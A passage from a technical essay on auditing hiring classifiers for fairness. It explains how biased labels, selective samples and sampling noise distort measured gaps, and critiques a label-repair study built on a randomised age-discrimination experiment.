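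| Online biographies | Short professional biographies collected from the web | People without such a biography, and any application or decision |
| Practice interviews | Videos of 733 undergraduates | Real job seekers and a real job |
| Crowd workers' ratings | 10,000 YouTube clips of people talking | An employer and a vacancy |
| Synthetic résumés | Biographies combined with face photographs and invented qualifications | Any bias in scoring that the creators did not add |

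Synthetic data are useful for testing whether a method can find a bias of known size. For example, the creators of the synthetic résumés in the table lowered some candidates' scores according to their gender and ethnicity. Such data can't show how biased real employers are, because the creators chose how much bias to add.

Researchers may also guess applicants' group membership. One dataset contains 135 résumés from applicants for finance jobs in Singapore. The researchers inferred ethnicity from where the applicants had studied and first worked, counting anyone who had completed their education in China as ethnically Chinese. In another dataset, of just under a million résumés from a Dutch recruitment company, the gender labels were inferred from first names. If these guesses are wrong more often for some people than for others, even a simple selection rate will be inaccurate.

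Crowd workers' judgments are easier to collect than recruiters' decisions, but they often measure something different. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) published 38,400 such judgments in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. Each participant read eight biographies from the web, four of people in one occupation, such as surgeon, and four of people in a similar one, such as physician. They then chose the four people they thought had the first occupation. Only some participants saw an algorithm's recommendations.

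The correct answer was the person's stated occupation, so the labels do not depend on a recruiter's opinion. This makes the dataset useful for studying how recommendations change people's choices. But nobody in it had applied for a job, and the task tested whether people could recognise a surgeon, not whether they could choose a good one. Peng and colleagues also put equal numbers of men and women in each occupation on every list, so the data contain no information about who would have applied.

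Of the 20 datasets in the survey, 11 cover the search for candidates and eight cover screening, but none covers the final choice after interviews. Only six include race or ethnicity, and most record gender as either male or female. None includes disability, religion or sexual orientation, so researchers can't use them to test whether a classifier treats people fairly on those grounds.

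## Why a larger sample does not remove the error

The hiring datasets in the last section range from 135 résumés to nearly a million. The larger ones are not necessarily more reliable, because a fairness measure can be wrong for three reasons and a larger sample helps with only one of them.

Suppose an auditor wants to know a classifier's false positive rate among everyone who might apply for a job, judged by the labels they deserve. The auditor has a random sample of one employer's records. Then

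measured rate − true rate = sampling noise + effect of selection bias + effect of label bias.

The first term is the difference between the sample and all the employer's records. The second is the difference between those records and the ones the employer would have if everyone had applied. The third is the difference between the labels recorded for all those people and the labels they deserved.

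The typical size of the noise is the standard error. For a rate p measured on n randomly chosen people, it is √(p(1 − p) / n), so an auditor needs four times as many people to halve it. The other two terms do not depend on n. They may partly cancel if they have opposite signs, but a larger sample does not make that more likely. The average squared error is

(effect of selection bias + effect of label bias)² + p(1 − p) / n,

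and as n grows, only the second part disappears.

### A precise estimate of a false gap

The fair classifier for the invented pool has a false positive rate of 12.5% in group B and zero in group A when measured against the recorded labels, because 100 overlooked applicants are labeled undeserving. The true gap between the groups' false positive rates is zero. We can treat the pool as a random sample from a much larger population with the same proportions, and let the sample grow.

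| Recorded negatives in group B | Standard error, in points | 95% confidence interval for the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.17 | 10.2 to 14.8 points | 11 |
| 8,000 | 0.37 | 11.8 to 13.2 points | 34 |
| 80,000 | 0.12 | 12.3 to 12.7 points | 107 |

All the uncertainty comes from group B, because the classifier and the recruiters agree about everyone in group A. With correct labels, intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. Here the true gap is zero, and none of the intervals comes near it. Collecting a hundred times as much data would make the interval a tenth as wide, but it would still be centered on the same wrong number.

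### Mistakes that ignore the group

Recruiters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with discrimination, such as overlooking a line on a résumé. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes errors that occur at random, errors that depend on the correct label, and errors that also depend on a person's features, such as their group. Its example of group-dependent error is a hiring process biased toward men, which accepts too many men and rejects too many women.

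When an auditor compares two groups, whether mistakes unrelated to the group cancel out depends on the base rates. Suppose recruiters miss one in six deserving applicants in every group and call back no undeserving ones. The fair classifier selects exactly the deserving applicants.

| | 30% deserve a callback | 50% deserve a callback |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 600 |
| Deserving applicants | 180 | 300 |
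| Deserving applicants whom recruiters miss | 30 | 50 |
| Recorded negatives | 450 | 350 |
| Fair classifier's recorded false positive rate | 6.7% | 14.3% |

If 30% of both groups deserve a callback, both rates are too high by the same amount and the gap is correctly zero. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B deserve one, the same carelessness by recruiters produces a false gap of 7.6 points, and the classifier seems to favour group A. This happens because group A has more deserving people for recruiters to miss and fewer undeserving people to dilute the mistakes. A larger sample would make the estimate of this false gap more precise but would not remove the gap.

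The boundary between random mistakes and label bias is therefore less clear than it looks. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch in which the chance that a label is correct differs between groups. In the second case, 8.3% of group A's labels and 5% of group B's are wrong, which fits the formula in that definition even though the recruiters were equally careless with everyone.

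Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, tested the effect of random label errors. They kept a classifier fixed, reversed up to 30% of the labels in its test set, and measured its calibration error, the gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. In one income-prediction task, reversing 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. On every dataset, the change was larger for the smallest demographic group than for the largest.

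They attribute this to the small number of people in the minority group. That can't be the whole explanation, because a group's size affects the average change less than it affects how much the result varies between sets of random errors. Differences in base rates or in the classifier's initial calibration may also have contributed. In a separate experiment, training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels protected the larger group better than the smaller one.

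Correcting a false gap can do harm, as the attempt to fix the fair classifier showed. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows more generally that when labelling errors differ between groups, equalizing a classifier's measured rates across those groups can reduce both its accuracy and its fairness.

### What a large convenience sample is worth

The effect of selection has an exact formula, which Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived for any sample, random or not:

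sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between the quantity and being in the data, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N for a population of N people. If people choose whether to take part, ρ need not shrink as the population grows.

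In the last section's example, half of the undeserving people in group B did not apply. That left 650 of the 1,000, and 46.2% of them deserved a callback, compared with 30% of the whole group. Here f is 0.65, so the middle factor is 0.73. The standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.46, and ρ is 0.48. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.16, the difference between 46.2% and 30%.

Meng also calculates an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people who would give the same average squared error. It is approximately

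f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

For the 650 applicants, this comes to eight. An employer with records on 65% of the group would learn no more about the group's base rate than someone who drew eight people at random. If the group and the number of records were both 100 times larger, the result would still be about eight, because the formula depends on the share of the population in the data, not the number of people.

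A correlation of 0.48 is large, but much smaller ones also greatly reduce the value of a sample when the population is large. In a survey before the 2016 American presidential election, Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and planning to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 400 random answers. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people, chosen to match the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Before weighting, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth about 19 random ones for estimating Trump's vote share, and the 88 in Wyoming were worth about 17.

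#### The vaccination surveys

Three online surveys of American adults in 2021 are a clear example. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared their estimates of how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine with official counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
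|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The Facebook survey's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a graph, but its effective sample size in April was below 10. The smallest survey's intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Its organisers recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave internet access to those without it.

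The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, and its organisers did not weight for education. But the Census survey was weighted for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Respondents probably differed from nonrespondents in ways the weights did not capture.

Fairness tests compare groups, so a bias that affected every group equally would cancel out. The Facebook survey's organisers had made a similar argument when they advised people to use it for comparisons over time and between places. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey exaggerated the growth in vaccination. In March, its ranking of the states also agreed poorly with the official ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, although the survey's overall error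 had grown. Comparisons can therefore be reliable despite a bias, but an analyst with only the survey could not have known in which month to trust them.

The advantage of the Axios-Ipsos survey was its recruitment method, not its small size. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, with a median error of 9.8 points across all 34.

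#### What is missing in hiring

Bradley and colleagues could calculate the data defect because the government had counted the doses. Meng points out that nobody can estimate ρ directly from the sample, since everyone in the sample took part. Employers have no official count of deserved callbacks to compare with their records.

Meng's formula also assumes that the recorded values are correct, so when applied to callbacks, it accounts for selection bias but not label bias. *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) extends it to imperfect medical tests. The extra term depends on the test's error rates and the rates at which infected and uninfected people get tested. By the same reasoning, an employer would also need to know how often the labels were wrong to work out the effect of selection on its records.

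### How more labels can make a classifier worse

More data can make a classifier's decisions worse. In the earlier example with three kinds of résumé, 70% of the middling applicants in group B deserved a callback, but recruiters called back only 47%. Suppose a classifier selects these applicants only if most of those in its training data received a callback. Selecting them is the right decision, and a classifier with little data will sometimes make it by luck, but this becomes less likely as the data grows.

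| Middling applicants from group B in the training data | Chance that the classifier selects such applicants |
|---|---|
| 21 | 38% |
| 201 | 17% |
| 2,001 | 0.1% |

With more examples, the classifier learns the recruiters' behaviour more reliably, including their bias.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky found a similar effect in experiments on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses whose labels would be most useful to obtain next. They used American census records labelled by whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. To create a second set of labels without the gender gap, they changed randomly chosen women's labels from negative to positive until women and men had the same base rate. The algorithms used only the original labels, starting with ten labelled people and acquiring more labels one at a time up to a limit of 200.

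One of the five algorithms was designed to improve fairness as it collected data. On the original labels, it seemed to be more accurate for women than for men, and the gap shrank as it acquired more labels. On the second set of labels, it was less accurate for women, and the gap grew. The true positive rates showed the same contrast.

This kind of error can affect which data is collected. Some of the algorithms collect more data about whichever group has worse results, and with the original labels that group appeared to be men. The original labels were also a misleading basis for choosing between algorithms, because the algorithm with the smallest accuracy gap on those labels had the largest gap on the second set.

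The researchers found the same patterns with 1,471 Twitter posts that crowd workers had checked for offensive language. For each post, the researchers used the label from its rater most biased against African American English, and compared the results with more carefully collected labels. This was deliberately a worst case, and the census experiment used an invented correction, so neither experiment measures how often the problem occurs in practice. Li and colleagues want people to consider whether the labels are biased before collecting data, but they do not argue against collecting it.

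### Why the usual statistical checks miss both biases

Developers have several standard ways to check whether a result is reliable. All of them reuse the same records.

In cross-validation, a developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains the classifier on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. This makes the result depend less on any one split but, like a single split, it can't reveal a bias that all the parts share.

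Bootstrapping estimates sampling noise by drawing many new samples from the existing records, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculating the result for each. For the fair classifier, the recalculated gaps would cluster around 12.5 points. Because every new sample comes from the same records, bootstrapping cannot add people who never applied or correct wrong labels.

A significance test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the population had no gap. Even with 800 recorded negatives, the false gap is about 11 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap in the recorded labels is real, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that the classifier caused it. The classifier that copies the recruiters has a gap of exactly zero in a sample of any size, so no test will flag it.

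These methods all fail because the employer's records would be the same whether recruiters had overlooked 100 deserving people in group B or judged everyone correctly, so no calculation from those records can distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their definition of label bias, writing that it "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone". An auditor needs outside information, such as an experiment or a defensible assumption about what the groups deserve.

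### When noise is the larger problem

Sampling noise is still a serious problem in audits that divide applicants into many small groups, for example by race, sex and age together. Noise can move a single group's rate up or down, but it tends to make the differences among many groups look larger than they are. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give the formula for the variance, a common measure of spread:

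expected variance of the measured rates = variance of the true rates + average squared standard error.

In one simulation, 5,000 people are divided into 100 groups of 50, and a classifier is 80% accurate for every group. The true variance in accuracy between groups is zero, but each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the best and worst groups would typically appear about 28 points apart.

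Lum and colleagues correct the variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error. Bootstrapping the corrected variance adds a second layer of noise because it resamples the data. When the groups were truly equal, none of the 95% intervals contained the true value of zero, with or without the correction. After the researchers subtracted both layers of noise, more than 99% of the intervals contained zero. They then tried both methods on a real classifier using census data. The ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

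The impact ratio has the same weakness, because its denominator is the highest selection rate of any group, and that rate may be the highest only by chance. Suppose a tool gives applicants from ten groups the same 30% chance of selection, and each group has 50 applicants. The highest and lowest selection rates would typically be about 40% and 20%, giving an impact ratio near 0.5. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the ratio would be about 0.94.

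Noise can also hide discrimination. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how small a group can be before a test has no chance of finding a disadvantage. If a classifier rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for the result to be statistically significant, even if all of them are rejected. This is because 35 people who each had a 90% chance of rejection would all be rejected 2.5% of the time. A smaller group may face severe discrimination that no test can confirm, so the lack of a significant gap does not show that the group was treated fairly.

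*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a measure that counts only the part of a gap that noise can't plausibly explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval. This prevents false alarms about small groups when the labels are correct, but if the labels are biased, more data make a false gap look larger. For the fair classifier's false gap, the measure would be 10.2 points with 800 recorded negatives and 12.3 points with 80,000.

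Whether noise or bias is the larger problem depends on the size of the bias as well as the number of people. The 12.5-point error exceeds the standard error once group B has more than seven recorded negatives. A bias of 2.1 points, the racial gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found, would exceed it only with about 830 applicants in each group, at a contact rate of 24%. A bias of 7 points, roughly the gap between the youngest and oldest applicants in the large age experiment, would need about 50 in each group. For a small employer with a few dozen applicants from a group, noise is therefore the first concern. For a vendor with hundreds of thousands of records, noise in comparisons between large groups is negligible, and any substantial error is likely to come from the labels or from who is in the data.

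## A test on 40,000 fictitious job applications

An employer's own records can't show whether its recruiters discriminated, but a randomised experiment provides some of the missing evidence. In their large age experiment, Neumark, Burn and Button assigned ages to fictitious applicants at random, so younger and older applicants should have received callbacks at the same rate. Sariola and colleagues used this to create a second set of labels for the same applications, then compared how fair their classifiers looked on the recorded labels and on the new ones.

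The two sets of labels often led to opposite conclusions about fairness. Classifiers that seemed to favour older applicants when tested on the recorded labels seemed to discriminate against them when tested on the new ones. The researchers call the first result an "illusion of fairness", but that description is right only if the new labels are closer to the ones applicants deserved. The experiment provides good evidence for equal callback rates, but much less evidence about which labels to change.

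### Training and scoring the classifiers

The classifiers learned to predict callbacks from 18 pieces of information, which Sariola and colleagues list in an extended version of their paper. These include the applicant's age group, sex and city, the occupation, and details such as typing speed and volunteering. The researchers merged the two older age bands into one.

They trained two kinds of classifier. One was a random forest, which combined 50 decision trees that each sorted applications through a series of questions. The other was a small neural network. They averaged the results of five-fold cross-validation.

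Each classifier selected the 16% of test applicants with the highest scores. Without this fixed selection rate, a classifier that selected more applicants would have had higher false positive rates in both groups, and the classifiers would have been hard to compare.

The researchers measured fairness by

gap = false positive rate of younger applicants − false positive rate of older applicants.

A positive gap means that, among applicants labeled as people who should not get a callback, the classifier selects younger applicants more often than older ones. The researchers read this as discrimination against older applicants. A gap of 0.04 is a difference of four percentage points.

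### Equalising callback rates by deletion

In the recorded data, employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones. Deleting some training data is a common way to prevent a classifier from learning such a difference. Sariola and colleagues deleted randomly chosen older applicants without a callback until both groups had the same callback rate. In the full dataset, this would remove about 6,300 of the 21,945 older applicants whom employers had not called back.

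Deleting applicants from the training data does not correct any labels. An older applicant whom an employer wrongly rejected is either deleted or kept with the wrong label. The researchers argue that the classifier therefore still learns the employers' discrimination.

This is true of the individual labels, but the classifier learns callback rates for different kinds of résumé, and deletion may correct those rates quite well. Suppose employers overlook a quarter of the deserving older applicants, whatever their résumé. If 10% of older applicants with one kind of résumé deserve a callback, 7.5% receive one, and deletion on this scale raises the rate to about 10.3%. If 30% deserve a callback, 22.5% receive one, and deletion raises the rate to about 29%. Deletion works less well if the age penalty varies between kinds of applicant, as it did in the original experiment, where older women in retail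 fared especially badly.

### Virtual twins

To decide which labels to change, the researchers estimated an individual treatment effect for each applicant, which is how much the chance of a callback would change if only the applicant's age were different. For an applicant with characteristics x,

effect = P(callback | x, younger) − P(callback | x, older).

The simplest way to estimate it would be to compare younger and older applicants who match on everything else, but with so many characteristics, some combinations occur only once.

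The researchers instead used a method called virtual twins. Foster, Taylor and Ruberg (2011) developed it in *Subgroup identification from randomized clinical trial data* to find patients who benefit unusually from a drug. The researchers first train a random forest on all the data to predict callbacks, with age as one of the inputs. They then make a copy of each applicant that differs only in age, and use the forest to predict the chance of a callback for both. If the predictions are 10% for an older applicant and 30% for her younger copy, the estimated effect of age on her chance is 20 percentage points.

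### Changing the labels

The repair changes labels in pairs, taking a callback from one younger applicant and giving one to an older applicant, until the two groups have equal callback rates. It takes callbacks from the younger applicants with the largest estimated effects, since age seems to have helped them most.

Equalizing the callback rates in the full dataset requires changing about 408 labels in each group, or about 2% of all labels in total, and gives both groups a rate of 15.7%. The method keeps the total number of callbacks the same, as if discrimination had only moved callbacks from older applicants to younger ones. The experiment supports equal rates but, as explained earlier, doesn't establish what the shared rate should be.

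The researchers use a small example to show that relabelling can increase the measured gap. A classifier wrongly selects 30 of 100 younger applicants with a negative label and 20 of 100 older ones, so the gap in false positive rates is 0.10. The repair then removes callbacks from 20 younger applicants, 15 of whom the classifier had selected, and the younger group's rate rises to 45 / 120, or 37.5%. It also gives callbacks to 20 older applicants, 15 of whom the classifier had selected, and the older group's rate falls to 5 / 80, or 6.25%. The gap is now 0.31, although the classifier has not changed.

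### The results

The table shows the main results. "Equalised" means the researchers deleted older refusals from the training data, and "repaired" means they changed labels.

| Classifier | Training data | Test labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Unchanged | Recorded | 0.038 |
| Random forest | Equalised | Recorded | −0.031 |
| Random forest | Equalised | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Random forest | Repaired | Repaired | 0.017 |
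| Neural network | Equalised | Repaired | 0.095 |

When tested against the recorded labels, deletion seemed to overcorrect, because the forest now favoured older applicants. But the forest seemed to discriminate against older applicants about as much as it had without any correction when tested against the repaired labels. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the gap by 60%, from 0.042 to 0.017, and lowered the forest's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks applicants, by about one point.

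The paper's best-known figure, a disparity of about 10%, is the neural network's 0.095. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on résumé-screening tools, cites it as the disparity that remained "once label bias in the test data was corrected". The repaired labels are estimates, but this wording implies that they are correct.

Sariola and colleagues also deleted older applicants with callbacks until the groups' callback rates differed by ten points, which made the discrimination in the data about twice as strong. The forest trained on equalised data had a gap of −0.038 on the recorded labels and 0.133 on the repaired ones. With repaired training data, the gap was 0.049.

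### How far the repair could move the gap

Changing about 2% of the labels reversed the verdict on the forest, but this result depends heavily on which labels the method changed. Random changes within each group would have had almost no effect. The forest trained on unchanged data had an AUC of only 0.576, where guessing gives 0.5, so it selected people with callbacks only slightly more often than people without them. If the equalised forest was similarly weak, random changes would have moved its gap by less than half a point.

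Nearly all of the change must therefore come from relabeling people the classifier had selected. The method makes this likely, because a younger applicant can have a very large estimated effect only if the forest gives them a high chance of a callback. Another classifier trained on much the same data will tend to select that person too. When the repair removes the callback, the selection becomes a false positive.

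Even so, the reported change in the gap is larger than the method should allow. The gap would increase most if the classifier had selected every applicant whose label changed. With 408 changes in each group, the false positive rate would then rise by up to 3.6 points for younger applicants and fall by up to 1.9 points for older ones, so the gap could change by at most 5.5 points. The reported change, from −0.031 to 0.042, is 7.3 points. In the version with doubled discrimination, the same calculation gives a maximum of 11.4 points, but the reported change is 17.1.

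The repair may have changed more labels than it needed to equalize callback rates, or the two scores may have come from forests that selected different people. The paper describes neither possibility and says that comparing the two scores isolates the effect of biased test labels.

### Which older applicants gain a callback

There is also a contradiction in how the paper chooses older applicants. The text says that the repair should change labels where age was decisive, which for an older applicant means that being younger would have led to a callback. These applicants should have the largest estimated effects. But the algorithm as printed chooses those with the smallest. Consider two older applicants whom employers refused:

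| | Chance if younger | Chance if older | Estimated effect | Which rule changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 30% | 10% | 20 points | The rule in the text |
| Second applicant | 12% | 15% | −3 points | The printed algorithm |

The printed version gives a callback to the second applicant, whom age does not seem to have harmed at all.

This may be a misprint. If the program subtracted in the opposite direction for older applicants, those with the smallest numbers would indeed be the ones age had harmed most. The researchers link to their code, which should show what they did.

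The difference between the printed rule and the rule in the text could affect the results. The printed rule tends to pick older applicants whose scores are already fairly high at their actual age, and the classifier is more likely to have selected them. Giving them callbacks removes false positives and makes the gap look worse for older applicants. The rule in the text tends to pick older applicants with low scores at their actual age, whom the classifier probably rejected. If the classifier selected about 16% of older applicants with negative labels, the choice of rule could change the older group's false positive rate by up to 0.019, nearly half of the 0.042 gap.

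### Can the method find the biased labels?

Even a perfect estimate of the treatment effect usually doesn't show whether a particular refusal was due to age. If no employer prefers older applicants, the shortfall of about 1,190 callbacks calculated earlier means age decided only about one refusal in 18. Age reduces the chance of a callback much more than average for the first applicant in the table, but her refusal was probably not due to age either. Employers would refuse 90 of 100 older applicants like her, and only 20 of those refusals would be due to age, so changing the label would be wrong more than three times out of four.

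The estimates also don't account for differences between employers, because the 18 inputs include the occupation and city but not the company. Kline, Rose and Walters found that a few companies accounted for much of the racial discrimination in their experiment, and age discrimination may be similarly concentrated. Two older applicants with the same details get the same estimated effect, even if a discriminating employer rejected one and a fair employer rejected the other.

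Another problem is that age affects more than one input. The extended paper by Sariola and colleagues lists a "résumé type" among the inputs, with categories such as young, middle and old. If the researchers changed only the age group when they made a virtual twin, the younger twin of an older applicant would still have an older person's résumé type. Part of the age penalty in the forest's predictions might come from the résumé type, and the estimate would miss that part. The paper doesn't say whether they changed or removed this input.

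A single forest may also make too little use of age. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) examines this problem in a study of an attempt to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The treatment predicted the outcome only weakly compared with the other inputs, and the trees very rarely used it, which pulls estimated effects towards zero. A later review, *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (2020), places the virtual-twins method in the same family. In the repair, equal callback rates determine the number of changes, so underestimating every effect by the same proportion would do no harm. But random differences between trees could largely determine the ranking.

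To guard against such errors, Foster and colleagues used 1,000 trees and added inputs that combined the treatment with each characteristic. When predicting a patient's outcome under the treatment actually received, they used only trees that had not been trained on that patient. Otherwise a forest can partly memorise the outcome, which can then look like an effect of the treatment. Sariola and colleagues avoided this problem in the test set by estimating effects with a forest trained on other data. They do not say how they avoided it when repairing the training set.

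#### Evidence from medical trials

The method's record in simulated trials is mixed. Foster and colleagues simulated trials with 1,000 patients in which about a quarter benefited more than the rest. One version of the method found 47% of these patients on average, and just over half of the patients it selected belonged to the group. With 2,000 patients, it found 68%. But when the treatment worked equally well for everyone, it reported a subgroup that benefited more at least 72% of the time in nearly all the settings they tried.

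In *A permutation procedure to detect heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized clinical trials*, Wolf, Koopmeiners and Vock found an even higher rate of false discoveries. With standard settings, virtual twins produced apparent differences in treatment effect between patients in 99% to 100% of simulated trials where the effect was the same for everyone. They could reduce this rate to a chosen level, such as 5%, by repeatedly shuffling which patients were marked as treated and measuring how large the apparent differences became by chance.

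These false discoveries come from a second step, which fits a simple model to the estimated effects to find patterns. The label repair skips that step and uses the estimates directly. But it has a similar weakness, because some applicants will always have the largest estimates, even if age affects everyone equally.

The age data are much larger than these simulated trials, but their size may not be enough to give reliable estimates. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 methods on two trials of aspirin for stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. In the training data, patients whom a model predicted aspirin would harm did worse with it, and those it predicted would benefit did better. The pattern disappeared in the test data, and none of the 17 methods gave reliable estimates. This may be because aspirin's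 effect varied little between patients.

The same check would work on the age data. Researchers could sort the test applicants by estimated effect and compare the actual callback rates of younger and older applicants at each level. Because age was assigned at random, a larger gap among applicants with larger estimates would be good evidence that the method had found real differences. Sariola and colleagues do not report this comparison.

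### Training and testing with the same rule

The lowest gap for the forest, 0.017, came from repairing both the training and test labels. This is weak evidence that the repair makes classifiers fairer. If the method wrongly identifies age as an advantage for applicants with a certain kind of résumé, it will remove callbacks from those applicants in both sets. The classifier will learn the error, and the test will count it as correct. Earlier, a classifier that copied biased recruiters got a perfect score for a similar reason.

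A fairer comparison would use test labels that did not come from the repair. Researchers could start with labels they treat as correct and add a known amount of bias, as Legast and colleagues did with students' results, then count how many biased labels the repair found and how many correct ones it changed. Sariola and colleagues recommend further simulations and acknowledge that the repair may introduce new biases. They also note that they compared it with only one other correction, on one dataset and one protected characteristic.

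Because the two older age bands are merged, the repair also equalizes callback rates only between younger applicants and everyone aged 49 or over. Most of the extra callbacks could go to people around 50, and applicants in their mid-sixties, who faced the largest penalty, might still be worse off.

The classifiers' low accuracy also limits what the experiment can show about hiring software. The forest was correct for about 78% of applications, while rejecting everyone would have been correct for about 84%. This is unsurprising because the applications were deliberately similar and the inputs included little about the employer. A classifier trained on real applicants, whose qualifications differ much more, might behave differently.

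### What selection rates would show

Comparing the two age groups' selection rates would be much simpler and could avoid most of these problems. The groups had comparable qualifications by design, so a fair classifier should select them at about the same rate. Researchers could measure these rates by running each classifier on unaltered test applications, without relying on the recorded callbacks or the repair. The paper reports AUC and gaps in false positive rates, but not the selection rates for each age group.

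The false positive rates alone are not enough to answer the question. On the repaired labels, both groups have a callback rate of 15.7%. Suppose a classifier selects 16% of each group but does no better than chance in the younger group, so its true and false positive rates there are both 16%. If its false positive rate in the older group is 11.8%, its true positive rate there must be about 39%. The gap in false positive rates is then 0.042, the same as the forest's, even though the classifier selects both groups at the same rate. The gap arises because the classifier is better at identifying deserving applicants in the older group. An auditor who compared true positive rates would conclude that it disadvantaged the younger group.

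The reported figures allow a rough estimate of the selection rates. When a classifier predicts this poorly, its false positive rate in each group is close to its selection rate. The gap of −0.031 on the recorded labels therefore suggests that the forest trained on equalised data selected about 17% of the older applicants and 14% of the younger ones. Changing the test labels doesn't change whom the forest selected, so unless the figure of 0.042 came from a forest that selected different applicants, older applicants still had the higher selection rate when the repaired labels seemed to show discrimination against them.

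"Illusion of fairness" is therefore a doubtful description of the forest's result. Both the recorded labels and the estimated selection rates suggest that deletion overcorrected. The neural network's result is harder to judge because, for the main experiment, the paper's text gives only its gap on the repaired labels.

Older applicants were overrepresented among those selected, even though deletion gave both groups the same callback rate in training. One possible explanation is that the forest's scores varied more among older applicants. Two groups with the same average score can still contribute different shares of the top 16%.

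### An imbalance in Spanish skills

Selection rates are easy to interpret here because the experiment balanced qualifications between the age groups. Sariola and colleagues also removed that balance to imitate the selection bias in an ordinary employer's records. Applicants who listed Spanish were more likely to receive a callback, and in the original data listing Spanish was unrelated to age. The researchers deleted some older applicants who listed Spanish and some younger ones who did not. In the most extreme version, 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones listed it.

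The two sets of labels now disagreed even more about the classifiers trained on equalised data:

| Classifier | Gap on recorded labels | Gap on repaired labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.08 | 0.145 |
| Neural network | −0.11 | 0.27 |

By the paper's definition, the neural network seemed to discriminate against younger applicants on the recorded labels and much more strongly against older ones on the repaired labels. In one sentence, the paper calls the 0.27 a disadvantage for younger applicants, which contradicts its definition. Classifiers trained on repaired data had the smallest gaps on repaired test labels, but even they favoured younger applicants when the imbalance was greatest.

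The repaired labels are harder to defend here than in the main experiment. Suppose employers ignore age and call back 20% of applicants with Spanish and 15% of those without it. With the most extreme imbalance, 19.5% of younger applicants and 15.5% of older ones would receive a callback. The repair would treat this four-point difference as discrimination and change labels until it disappeared.

Whether that is right depends on which of the two assumptions described by Favier and colleagues applies. Under statistical parity, the groups deserve equal callback rates despite the difference in Spanish. Under the other assumption, people with the same relevant record deserve the same chance, so the younger group in this altered sample deserves more callbacks if Spanish is relevant to the job. The 0.27 may therefore combine age discrimination with a real difference in skills.

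The lead author has made a similar point about corrections that equalise outcomes in *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025). The work describes adding "justified bias" to the age data by making one group more qualified, which seems to refer to these Spanish experiments. Popular corrections then began to create discrimination, because they removed differences that came from real qualifications. The label repair also equalises callback rates, so the same objection applies to the labels that produced the 0.27.

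## Correcting the labels, or bounding the error, without an experiment

The age experiment justified the assumption that younger and older applicants deserved equal callback rates. An employer with only its own records has no such evidence, and many combinations of deserved labels and bias could have produced the same records. Every correction therefore needs an outside assumption, usually about how many people in each group deserved a callback.

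### What the records can rule out

Records can contradict an assumption. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with two invented datasets of men and women with degrees, the one of 100 people described earlier and another of 180. The table gives the number with a positive label, which we can think of as a callback.

| Degree | 100 people: men | 100 people: women | 180 people: men | 180 people: women |
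|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |

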